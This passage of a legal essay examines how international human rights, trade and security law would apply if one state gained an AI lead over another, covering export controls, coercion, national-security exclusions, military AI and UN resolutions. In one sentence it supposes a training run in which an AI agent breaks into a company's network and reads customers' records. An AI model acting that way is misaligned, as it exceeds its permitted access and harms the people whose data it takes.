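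For most chips, the stronger argument is that states are free not to trade. Chips have many uses, few people's health depends on a particular shipment, and buyers can often rent computing power instead. A general duty to sell chips would also come close to the duty to share technology that rich states have long rejected.

The argument for Principle 22 is much stronger in a case like the overnight shutdown of the hospitals' monitoring system. The principle already calls on states to respect human rights in the "design, implementation and termination" of sanctions they impose to meet other legal obligations. It would be odd to expect less when State A acts by choice. State A would also plead national security, but that separate defense would not explain why a hospital had no time to switch systems.

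American practice shows that a government can give people time to adjust. Under the November rule, some existing data centers have 90 days to obtain a license, and certain shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period. The June order gave Anthropic's customers no such period. The Commerce Department will accept public comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, so a university in Thailand can explain what it stands to lose. Under Maastricht Principle 14, the university should have had that opportunity before the rule took effect.

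### When a demand becomes coercion

When State A's diplomats demand that State B drop a tax or change its vote at the United Nations, State A is clearly responsible and intends the effect. The main rule here is non-intervention, which protects State B as a state. The International Court of Justice explained in *Nicaragua* that each state may freely choose its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. Another state breaks the rule if it uses coercion to influence those choices. Taxes and UN votes are State B's to decide, so the dispute is about whether State A has used coercion.

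The court found coercion in American support for the contras, but it did not consider the economic measures against Nicaragua a breach of the non-intervention rule. This is a serious problem for State B, because a full trade embargo is harsher than most threats about software. State B could reply that the judges dealt with the economic measures in a single sentence, gave no reasons, and ruled only on the action "here complained of".

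State B could also cite a 1970 UN declaration that forbids states to use economic measures to coerce one another into giving up sovereign rights. The United States had dismissed a similar declaration in 1965 as "only a statement of political intention", but the court noted that the United States made no such statement about the 1970 text.

As under Maastricht Principle 21, much depends on whether State B has an alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tax brings in $300 million a year. If State B can switch to another supplier for $100 million, it can refuse at the cost of four months' revenue. If there is no other supplier and losing the models would cost $5 billion, refusing would cost almost 17 years' revenue. The threat is the same in both cases, but the lack of another supplier makes it much harder to refuse, so a lead that breaks no rule can help to make a later demand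 unlawful.

State A may offer State B cheaper access to its software in return for a vote, because State B is no worse off if it declines. Threatening to withdraw existing access is harder to defend, even if State A is free to end the service for any reason. Many legal systems punish blackmail even when the blackmailer threatens something he is free to do, such as publishing a true story, so a right to end the service may not include a right to threaten to end it. The comparison with blackmail fits a threat over a UN vote, which has nothing to do with the software, better than a threat over State B's tax on State A's companies, which trading partners often negotiate about.

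If State B gives up the tax and then closes a clinic, the clinic's patients have a weaker claim than State B does, because State B's government chose what to cut and might have found the money elsewhere. Principle 24 of the Maastricht Principles requires states not to obstruct another government that is regulating companies to protect people's rights. It would help patients more if State A forced State B to abandon safety tests for medical AI. If a system that would have failed those tests then injured a patient, her injury would be a direct result of State A's demand.

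### How the four positions judge State A

The table applies each position to State A's conduct and to a bare lead, which State A holds without doing any of these things. The last column gives the strict American version of the narrow view. "No rights duty" there means that State A has no human rights duty toward people in State B, though other rules of international law may still apply.

| | Duties to everyone foreseeably affected | Duty to take care | Rights of peoples | Duties stop near the border |
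|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare lead | Lawful, but may increase duties to help | Lawful, but requires more care | Lawful if State B can become independent; disputed if it cannot | Lawful |
| Racing with weak safeguards | Breach if it creates a real risk to rights abroad | Breach if State A fails to take reasonable care against serious harm | Breach only if it harms a people's control over its future | No rights duty; the no-harm rule applies |
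| Denying chips and models | Breach if it blocks essential services or foreseeably impairs rights | Usually lawful | Breach if it keeps State B dependent | No rights duty; trade treaties may apply |
| Watching and influencing people | Breach if unjustified | Care is no excuse for deliberate spying; State B may rely on its sovereignty | Breach if it manipulates political choices | No rights duty; State B may rely on its sovereignty |
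| Extracting concessions | Breach if it coerces State B or impairs rights there | Unlawful if coercive, under the non-intervention rule | Breach if coercive | Unlawful if coercive, but only State B can complain |

All four positions accept that State A may gain a lead through better research and investment. They differ more over dominance. On the widest version of the collective view, lasting power over another people is wrong even if State A never uses it.

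On all four views, State A must also keep its treaty promises, including any promise to continue trading, and may not threaten force to control State B's taxes or votes. Coercion by other means is also unlawful on all four, although on the narrowest view the clerk has no claim of her own. None of the views settles when economic pressure becomes coercion, and *Nicaragua* still favors State A on that question.

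## Whether national security takes AI out of the reach of human rights law

State A can answer nearly every complaint from State B by saying that its AI program protects national security. This is partly true, because armed forces use models from companies that also serve hospitals and schools. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (2026), an appeal by civil society groups and individuals, cites an NBC investigation which reported that Anthropic's model Claude played a role in supporting American and Israeli attacks on Iran. But "national security exception" can refer to at least five different legal devices, and a government that meets the requirements of one may not meet those of the rest.

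### Five devices that share a name

An exclusion keeps a subject out of a treaty. A limitation clause lets a government restrict a particular right for a stated reason, and derogation lets it suspend some rights during an emergency. A trade exception excuses a breach of a trade agreement, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. The defense of necessity, part of the general law of state responsibility, can excuse a breach of many kinds of duty, but only in extreme circumstances.

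| Device | What the state must show | Who judges | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from a treaty | The activity belongs to the excluded subject | The state at first, then any body that interprets the treaty | Duties under other treaties and custom |
| Limitation clause within a right | A legal basis, a permitted aim, necessity and proportionality | National courts, human rights courts and treaty bodies | Rights without such a clause, such as freedom from torture |
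| Derogation (ICCPR Article 4) | An emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and measures it strictly requires | National courts and the ICCPR's treaty body | Life, freedom from torture and slavery, freedom of thought and religion, and a few others |
| Trade exception (GATT Article XXI) | A listed situation, such as war, and a plausible link to security | World Trade Organization (WTO) panels, though the United States disputes this | Any duty outside the trade agreement |
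| Necessity | The only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril | Any court or tribunal with power over the case | Peremptory rules, which allow no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide |

In ordinary times, limitation clauses matter most. Article 19 of the ICCPR allows restrictions on expression and information if a law provides for them and national security makes them necessary. The Human Rights Committee expects a government to identify the precise threat and show that the restricted speech has a direct and immediate connection to it. State A might pass this test if it blocked instructions for a particular cyberweapon, but not if it made every chatbot avoid criticism of its foreign policy.

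The ICCPR's article on privacy lists no permitted aims and forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. The article on religion is stricter. It allows limits on worship for reasons such as public safety and health, but the Human Rights Committee has pointed out that national security is not one of the permitted reasons.

ECNL (2023), a European civil society organization, argued that both Covenants allow states to restrict rights for national security only if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. That is roughly right for the ICCPR, but the ICESCR mentions national security only in its article on trade unions. For health, work and education, a general clause permits limits "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society", and State A would struggle to justify a hospital shutdown in State B on that ground.

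Derogation goes further than limitation, so its conditions are harder to meet. The government must officially proclaim an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and tell the other parties to the treaty which articles it is suspending and why. Its measures must be strictly required and consistent with the state's other international duties. The Human Rights Committee adds that the measures must be exceptional and temporary, which is a serious problem for a government that wants to rely on derogation to seek lasting dominance.

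Derogation poses a particular risk to foreigners. Article 4 of the ICCPR forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, but it does not list nationality, so State A could treat foreigners differently in an emergency if the difference was strictly required. The ICESCR has no derogation clause, and its treaty body says that states cannot justify failing to meet the minimum core of the right to health, which includes essential medicines.

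Article XXI of the GATT gives governments more latitude. It allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in situations concerning nuclear materials, trade in arms and other military supplies, or a war "or other emergency in international relations". A similar clause in the WTO's agreement on services would cover models that customers use over the internet. Both clauses apply only to the agreements that contain them. If a chip ban satisfied Article XXI, it would not breach the GATT, but a patient's right to health would still apply.

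Necessity is the hardest of the five to establish. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the state must have no other way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Its act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it harms, and it must not have contributed to the situation itself. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity and said that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. State A could fail the last of these conditions if it raced ahead with weak safeguards and its own models then caused a crisis.

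### What the AI convention leaves out

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, contains three exclusions, all in Article 3. Under one of them, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests. This exclusion rests on the understanding that these activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.

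According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with its Framework Convention on AI, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the rights. They must also be necessary and proportionate where the underlying human rights treaties require it. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the European Commission (2025) has likewise said that excluded activities must comply with human rights law "in any case". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". That is true of the convention's own duties, but a government that used AI to spy would still have to justify the spying under the ICCPR.

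It is less clear what happens if the government cannot justify the spying. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, treats the proviso as a reminder of existing obligations. On a stronger reading, compliance would be a condition of the exclusion, so a government that spied unlawfully would lose the exclusion and owe the convention's duties as well as its existing ones. The proviso's wording, "with the understanding that", gives this reading rather weak support.

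The word "applicable" is a bigger problem for people abroad. On the American view, the ICCPR does not apply to the clerk in State B, so a promise to respect applicable human rights law gives her no added protection. The explanatory report also says that the convention creates no new human rights or human rights obligations. The convention therefore does not settle the dispute about jurisdiction.

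The convention's research exclusion covers systems that developers have not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would not normally apply to a laboratory experiment on an isolated computer, but it probably would apply to a training run in which an AI agent broke into a company's network and read its customers' records.

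The third exclusion is the shortest and broadest: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It has no human rights proviso. According to the explanatory report, the drafters borrowed the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute and did not mean that military AI falls outside international law. Article 21 supports that explanation, because it preserves the human rights duties parties have under other treaties.

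A government cannot exclude a system from the convention just by finding one security use for it. Under the explanatory report, "dual use" systems remain covered so far as they are intended for purposes other than national security. Ordinary police work also remains covered unless national security is at stake. If State A's army and State B's hospitals used the same model, only the army's use would be excluded.

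The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories in October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. Four more are therefore needed, and at least three of those must come from member states because the EU is not one.

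The United States signed the convention on the first day but has not ratified it. China has not signed it and took no part in the negotiations. China could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public agency or a private company. This exclusion does not depend on respect for human rights, but all EU member states have duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not exclude national security.

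The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou explains that a system that police also use for public security must comply with the Act. Companies that sell to both kinds of customer might therefore have to build two versions. She doubts that many will find this profitable, so the exclusion may matter less in practice than its wording suggests. Her prediction is plausible for a small supplier, but much less so for a large AI company with a defense contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

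She also argues that the exclusion conflicts with the 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that EU law applies when a government makes private companies help with security work in a field that EU law covers. She concludes that EU data protection law still covers many security systems that the AI Act leaves out, but not systems that process only data about people outside the EU. That last point is probably too broad, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers organizations established in the EU wherever the people in their records live. Some people in State B could therefore benefit from it.

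The Act justifies its military exclusion by calling public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" (*Recital 24*, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Gaps in that law weaken this justification. Šišková and Medvedieva, in *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law*, find that no universal treaty governs AI in warfare and that existing conventions are not enough for the new weapons. Some of the Act's protection for civilian systems has also yet to take effect, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

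### Why judges might defer

A government sometimes cannot prove that a threat exists without making it worse. If State A explained in open court how a criminal could get a model to design a pathogen, it would be publishing instructions. The information may also have come from an informant, or from an ally that would stop sharing intelligence if a judge disclosed it.

Governments may also have to act within days. The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users ended before most courts could have held a full trial. Intelligence agencies see attacks that never become public, and they can ask experts to test what a new model can do. A judge who overrules these agencies may misjudge a danger she is poorly placed to understand, and the public cannot vote her out if an attack follows.

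Courts have stronger reasons to accept a government's judgment that a threat exists than to accept whatever it does in response. The European Court of Human Rights drew this distinction in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* in 2009. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The court accepted that there was an emergency but found the detentions disproportionate, because the law applied only to foreigners although British suspects could be just as dangerous.

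Knowing about threats also gives State A little information about the harm its response would do abroad. Its agencies may know who is trying to steal a model, but they would have to ask State B's doctors how many patients depend on it. Even if State A has to act before it can ask, a court could review the decision a month later and order the service restored.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain cited secrecy in refusing to produce its navy's orders, and the judges did not hold this against it. But in the Litvinenko case, Russia's refusal to hand over its files counted against it. Some countries let judges examine secret evidence in closed hearings, sometimes with a security-cleared lawyer representing the person who cannot see it. Closed hearings are a poor substitute for an open trial, but much better than taking the government's word.

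Šišková and Medvedieva write that the European Court of Human Rights leaves states very little discretion when they restrict rights for national security. The court's surveillance rulings allow more discretion than that. In *Big Brother Watch* in 2021, it gave governments wide discretion to decide whether they need bulk interception but less in how they run it, and it required safeguards at every stage, including independent authorization at the start. The same approach would suit AI, because a judge can check who approved a search without knowing more about the threat than the agency does.

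### How tribunals have treated security claims

In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States relied on a clause in its 1956 treaty with Nicaragua that allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The International Court of Justice contrasted this wording with the GATT's "which it considers necessary" and concluded that the court, not the United States, decides whether a measure is necessary.

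President Reagan had declared in May 1985 that Nicaragua's policies threatened American national security, and imposed the trade embargo. The court observed that the United States had been criticizing the same policies for four years, and found no evidence that they had become a threat to its essential security that month. It held that neither the embargo nor the mining of Nicaragua's ports was necessary. If State A cut off State B's access to AI during a tax dispute and then cited a danger it had known about for years, a court could similarly ask whether that danger had only then become a threat to State A's essential security.

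For decades, GATT members avoided a ruling on the phrase "which it considers necessary" in the treaty's security exception. The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking trucks and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security measures. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also told the panel that it could not review such claims.

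The panel disagreed with both governments. It decided for itself whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations. It counted armed conflict, heightened tension and general instability around a state as emergencies, but not ordinary political or economic disputes. A state may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must at least be a plausible way of protecting them. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain what it is protecting. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the transit restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

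The United States lost when panels applied the same kind of review to its own tariffs. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, arguing that cheap imports endangered industries its defense depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained. In December 2022 the panels accepted that the world was producing too much steel, but did not consider this an emergency in international relations.

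The US government called the reports flawed, said that the WTO could not review national security decisions, and announced that it would not remove the tariffs in response. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. As a result, the reports never became binding.

China requested WTO consultations over the American chip controls in December 2022. This is the first step in a dispute, and no panel has ruled on the complaint. The United States again replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Its legal position may be stronger on chips than it was on steel, because it can rely on the clause about military supplies as well as the one about emergencies. Advanced chips can be used to train models for an army, and the official reasons for the controls include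 China's military development. The argument would be weaker if the United States refused a license to a university in Brazil.

None of these trade panels considered the rights of individuals. The International Court of Justice's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall is a better precedent on those rights. Israel's security concerns were real, and the judges considered whether they justified the wall under several legal doctrines.

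Israel had notified a derogation only from the ICCPR's article on liberty, so the court applied the rest of the Covenant in full. It examined Israel's security claims and found that the wall's restrictions on movement failed the ICCPR's limitation clause because they were not necessary for Israel's security aims. It also found that the wall's effects on work, health and education did not meet the ICESCR's requirement that limits on rights promote the general welfare. The court rejected a defense of necessity because it was not convinced that the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel. Critics said the court had too little evidence about the attacks Israel faced.

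### State A calls its whole program a security matter

Suppose State A's legislature passes a one-sentence law declaring that all AI development, public and private, is a matter of national security. Assume that the Council of Europe's convention is in force, that State A has joined it along with the WTO and both Covenants, and that the claimants in State B are within State A's jurisdiction.

The declaration would exempt less from the AI convention than State A hopes. State A's intelligence agencies and army would be exempt, but a company's tutoring software for State B's schools has nothing to do with State A's security, whatever the law says. A clause like the one in the EU AI Act would exempt even less, because State A would have to show that a system had no purpose other than security.

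Under the ICCPR, State A must justify using software to search the journalist's messages, even if the AI convention does not cover that software. A one-sentence law is too vague to authorize the search because it does not specify whose messages officials may read, for how long or with whose approval. With a better law, State A could probably justify reading the messages of someone it reasonably suspected of planning an attack, but it would find it much harder to justify a search meant to discover the journalist's sources in State B's government.

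State A might instead try to suspend the right to privacy through derogation. That requires an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and a wish to stay ahead of a rival is not one. A major cyberattack on State A's power grid might be, but the derogation would have to end when the danger did. Even in that emergency, State A could not derogate from the right to life of patients in State B's intensive-care units.

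The security exception in trade law would probably cover a refusal to sell chips to a company that supplies a hostile army. It should not excuse State A for breaching a trade agreement to make State B drop its tax, because the *Russia – Traffic in Transit* panel warned governments against relabeling trade interests as security interests. Winning a WTO case over the hospital shutdown would not settle the patients' claim under the Covenants.

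Necessity might justify a single order, but it could not justify a program that runs for decades. If attackers were using a model to disable State A's hospitals, and the only way to stop them was to switch the model off for everyone, State A could plead necessity to State B for interrupting service there. The plea would probably fail if State A could have blocked the attackers' accounts instead, or if it knew that patients in State B would die as a result.

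State A's declaration therefore leaves most of its duties under the Covenants in place. It removes specific obligations in the AI convention that the Covenants mention only in general terms or not at all.

| Question about a security system | If the AI convention applied | Under the Covenants, which still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Must State A test it before first use? | Yes, where appropriate | Only as part of a general duty to protect rights |
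| Must State A record the risks it finds? | Yes | No specific duty |
| Can affected people get enough information to contest a decision? | State A must take measures to provide it, where appropriate | They have a right to a remedy under the ICCPR, but it does not specify AI records |
| Must an independent body oversee it? | Yes | No general AI supervisor, though privacy law may require oversight |
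| Must State A consider banning harmful uses? | Yes, if it considers them incompatible with rights | Unlawful uses are already forbidden, but no review is required |

The journalist keeps her right to privacy but loses the records that might show how a model came to flag her. If State A never tested the model or recorded its error rate, even a judge with full access to the files would learn little from them. In this respect, the exclusion harms people abroad more than it harms State A's citizens, who can at least press their legislature to ask questions.

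The convention's drafters could have protected secrets by exempting security agencies from disclosure alone, leaving their other duties in place. State A could then test an intelligence system, keep the results classified and show them only to an inspector with a security clearance. This would address the risk that publishing the results might help an attacker, since State A's having them would not. Nothing in the convention prevents a party from applying the remaining duties voluntarily.

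### Human rights and military AI in 2026

Military AI received more attention in 2026, partly because both the convention and the AI Act leave it out. Governments and campaigners discussed it at the United Nations in Geneva from June 15 to 17. In its recommendations for the meeting, *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), the advocacy group Privacy International asked states to stop using "defence" or "national security" as a blanket justification for avoiding regulation. It wanted them to show that every military AI system is legal, necessary, proportionate and independently overseen. It also proposed a moratorium on AI that helps decide whom to attack until governments agree on rules and effective safeguards.

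The groups behind the joint statement on AI-accelerated warfare went further that week and called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They argue that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm, and that faster targeting makes human approval a formality. Such a halt would also cover systems that warn soldiers away from civilians. The statement's examples also cannot prove that no fix could work.

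Privacy International is right that human rights law continues to apply in war. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the ICCPR does not cease to apply in wartime, except through derogation. But it added that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in battle are arbitrary. Proportionality also means something different under that law. A police officer may normally kill only to protect life, while a commander may attack a military target if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The four tests that Privacy International proposes therefore suit data collection and surveillance better than battlefield targeting.

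This complication hardly matters for State B, because the two countries are at peace. State A cannot invoke the law of armed conflict when its military intelligence system reads the clerk's messages, so it has to justify the system under the ordinary rules on privacy.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, moved during the year from urging regulation of autonomous weapons toward urging prohibition. On June 15 he asked governments to regulate them so that they would not become a "licence for atrocity crimes", according to News Times' *Robot weapons must not become ‘licence for atrocity crimes’* (2026). In September he said he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before. He joined calls to prohibit weapons that kill without human involvement, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). Ukraine had reportedly tested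 such weapons too.

The Council of Europe's convention excludes defense, but its human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, addressed military AI on November 13 in *AI in conflict* (2026). According to the Hungarian news report *Európa Tanács* (Ancsy, 2026), he said that armies would use AI and that the question now was whether people had enough control over it to keep its use lawful. He accepted that AI could help protect civilians if armies used it responsibly, but warned that technology developed for war could move into civilian life, where it could manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure.

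A meeting in Geneva from November 16 to 20 was about whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. O'Flaherty wanted governments to use it to make meaningful human control of force a legal requirement. Days after the meeting, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put warfare beyond human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

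A treaty of that kind would restrict some of the most dangerous things State A could do with its lead. It would not cover the intelligence system that reads the clerk's messages, or the official who decides which foreign hospitals may keep their software, because a human is already in control in both cases.

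## What governments accept, and who could rule on a claim

Experts, not governments, wrote most of the texts that help State B, including the Maastricht Principles and the general comments. A government that dislikes such a text can call it a proposal for what the law should be. State B would have to show that governments have accepted a duty toward people abroad, and then find somebody with the power to rule on its claim.

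### How acceptance becomes law

Lawyers cite official statements and votes on UN resolutions to show that states regard a customary rule as law, but a vote may prove little. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a General Assembly resolution can be evidence of custom, depending on its content and how states adopted it. The Assembly had condemned the use of nuclear weapons many times, but so many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained that the judges did not find a customary ban.

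The court had also said, in a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, that the practice behind a customary rule should include that of states whose interests are specially affected. The United States and China could claim to be specially affected because they build the most advanced AI, and State B could claim it because its hospitals rely on that AI. A state that objects clearly and consistently while a rule is forming is generally not bound by it. The United States has denied since 1995 that the ICCPR applies abroad, so it would have a good claim to be exempt from a new customary rule that extended the same duties abroad. Its objections also affect how the treaty is interpreted, because later practice is strong evidence of a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties agree.

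Surveillance is an example of how far governments have gone in accepting duties to people abroad. In December 2013, after the revelations about the National Security Agency, the UN General Assembly adopted a Brazilian and German resolution without a vote. The Assembly expressed deep concern about the effect of surveillance on human rights, "including extraterritorial surveillance", but did not say that the ICCPR protects people abroad. In 2022 President Biden ordered American agencies to keep their surveillance necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality. This practice helps State B, but Biden presented the order as policy, and a president can revoke it.

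### Türk's "particular obligation"

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has come close to saying that countries that lead in AI have a special duty. On September 7, 2026, he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he also asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, or things AI should never be allowed to do.

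A week later, Türk published an open letter. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a UN News story, quotes his statement that the few states that host leading frontier companies "have a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they do not. Türk wanted these states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do and make human rights due diligence compulsory. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He also asked the United States and China to align their rules so that competition would not become a race to the bottom.

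State B could quote the letter, but it offers little legal support. Türk is a UN official, so his statements are not state practice. The "obligation" could be the existing duty to protect people from companies, in which case it is unclear whether State A owes it to people in State B. His complaint that companies decide "which risks the world must accept" suggests that he meant people everywhere, but the passages in the UN News story do not mention jurisdiction. They also do not distinguish civilian from military customers. Türk wants the leading states to regulate their companies, which they could do without giving up their lead.

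### What the Human Rights Council adopted

On October 6, 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI, without a vote. Thirteen states sponsored it. Yuval Shany, who helped draft General Comment 36, summarizes the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*.

The resolution reaffirms that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI. It calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. The preamble, which explains a resolution's purpose without directing anyone to act, calls for impact assessments, technology transfer and access to open models, so that developing countries can participate fully in discussions about AI. According to Shany, the applicable law may include the law of armed conflict,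 so the resolution does not seem limited to civilian uses.

Bangladesh and other countries of the Global South led the negotiations. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, reports that the Council insisted in the text on keeping technical capacities from being concentrated in a few hands. The Council came no closer to criticizing AI dominance. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the text's recognition that AI wealth is highly concentrated, but regretted that it contains too little about surveillance. This is a particular loss for State B, because its people's strongest legal claim is about surveillance.

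When the UN Human Rights Council adopts a resolution without a vote, that shows only that no member asked for one. In 2023 China and India disassociated themselves from an earlier Council resolution on AI but let it pass, according to Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*. China had a seat again in 2026, but the United States did not, so US silence doesn't show consent. A request to "consider" human rights is also easy to accept, because a government can consider them without changing what it does.

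### The divided vote in the General Assembly

The General Assembly used to agree about AI more easily. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that in March 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution without a vote, co-sponsored by more than 120 other states. By February 2026 the United States was objecting to the UN's work on AI. It and Paraguay were the only states to vote against appointing the members of a new 40-person scientific panel, AP (2026) reported.

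In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and in which every UN member can vote, approved a Russian draft about AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarizes the UN's press release. Russian media counted 42 abstentions. The plenary was due to take up the draft in December.

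Few of the objections concerned human rights. The United States said the text favored particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions began. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The EU was not opposing global rules as such. *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that European Council President António Costa had asked in September for a "central role" for the UN in setting AI standards.

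The human rights clause in the Russian draft would have been hard to oppose. It requires that rights be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The American resolution of 2024 included almost exactly the same clause. *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), from the Russian state news agency's Chinese service, 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, reports that the draft also includes a statement that AI must not become the exclusive privilege of a few countries or companies. Sponsorship by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua is unlikely to have made the human rights clause more persuasive.

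| Text | How states adopted it | What it asks that could help people abroad | Military uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Without a vote | Stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Excluded |
| Human Rights Council resolution 63/15, October 2026 | Without a vote | Take measures against harm to rights; share knowledge and technology | Apparently included |
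| Second Committee draft, November 2026 | 79 to 57, awaiting the plenary | Respect rights throughout the life cycle; widen developing countries' access | Excluded |

State A cannot treat the 57 votes against the Russian draft as a rejection of human rights duties. The 79 votes for a sentence about privilege also do not prove that states accept a legal ban on dominance, especially since the leading AI state voted no. The texts repeat that human rights law applies to AI, which hardly anyone disputes, but they do not settle whether that law protects the clerk in State B.

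### Where the patients' relatives could go

Suppose State A has shut off the intensive-care system overnight, as in the earlier example, and the relatives of the dead patients want a ruling. The table shows what would happen if State A were the United States or China.

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Individual complaint to a treaty body | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| State complaint under the ICCPR | Possible, but without a ruling on who is right | Not a party |
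| International Court of Justice, lawsuit | No general consent | No general consent |
| International Court of Justice, advisory opinion | Possible, not binding | Possible, not binding |
| Regional human rights court | Not a party to one | Not a party to one |
| State A's own courts | Immunity for injuries abroad | No review of acts of state |

The relatives could not file a complaint with a UN treaty body, because neither country accepts individual complaints under any UN human rights treaty. They could send evidence to the committee that next reviews State A's record and hope it issues a critical recommendation. The Human Rights Council has a complaint procedure that needs no special consent, but it is for consistent patterns of gross violations, and events at three hospitals on one night probably don't qualify. The procedure is also confidential. According to ISHR, the Council this year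 closed a case against Tajikistan, the first to reach its plenary since 2014, without disclosing the outcome.

State B's government could complain about the United States under Article 41 of the ICCPR if, like the United States, it had accepted the procedure. The Human Rights Committee would then try to arrange a settlement. If no settlement was reached, the Committee's report would contain only a brief statement of the facts and the two sides' submissions. No state has ever used the procedure.

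The convention against racial discrimination has a state complaints procedure that binds all its parties, including the United States and China. But in a 2021 case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the International Court of Justice held that the convention's ban on discrimination by "national origin" does not cover current nationality. The procedure might help State B if State A's software singled out an ethnic group, but not if State A cut off hospitals because they were in State B.

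#### The International Court of Justice

The court hears lawsuits only between states that have consented. A state can consent in advance to nearly all cases. The United States did so in 1946 but withdrew its consent in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was pending. The People's Republic of China has never given such consent. Both the United States and China also rejected the clauses that would send disputes under the conventions on genocide, torture and racial discrimination to the court. State B might have an old commercial treaty that allows a lawsuit, as Nicaragua did, but the case would then be about trade and not the patients' right to life.

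Suing one of State A's partners would not get around this. The Netherlands, for example, has accepted the court's jurisdiction and controls an essential step in making advanced chips. But State B would need a complaint about the partner's own conduct, because the court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule that an absent state broke the law.

Even a judgment against State A could be hard to enforce. The UN Security Council may act against a state that ignores one, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the *Nicaragua* judgment.

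An advisory opinion is a better prospect, because no state has to consent to it. The General Assembly could ask what duties states have when AI developed under their control endangers people abroad. The request would not need unanimous support. The Assembly requested the nuclear weapons opinion in 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, a result not so different from the vote in November 2026. The court could then settle some of what its climate opinion left open about jurisdiction, although it might avoid the question again.

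#### Regional and national courts

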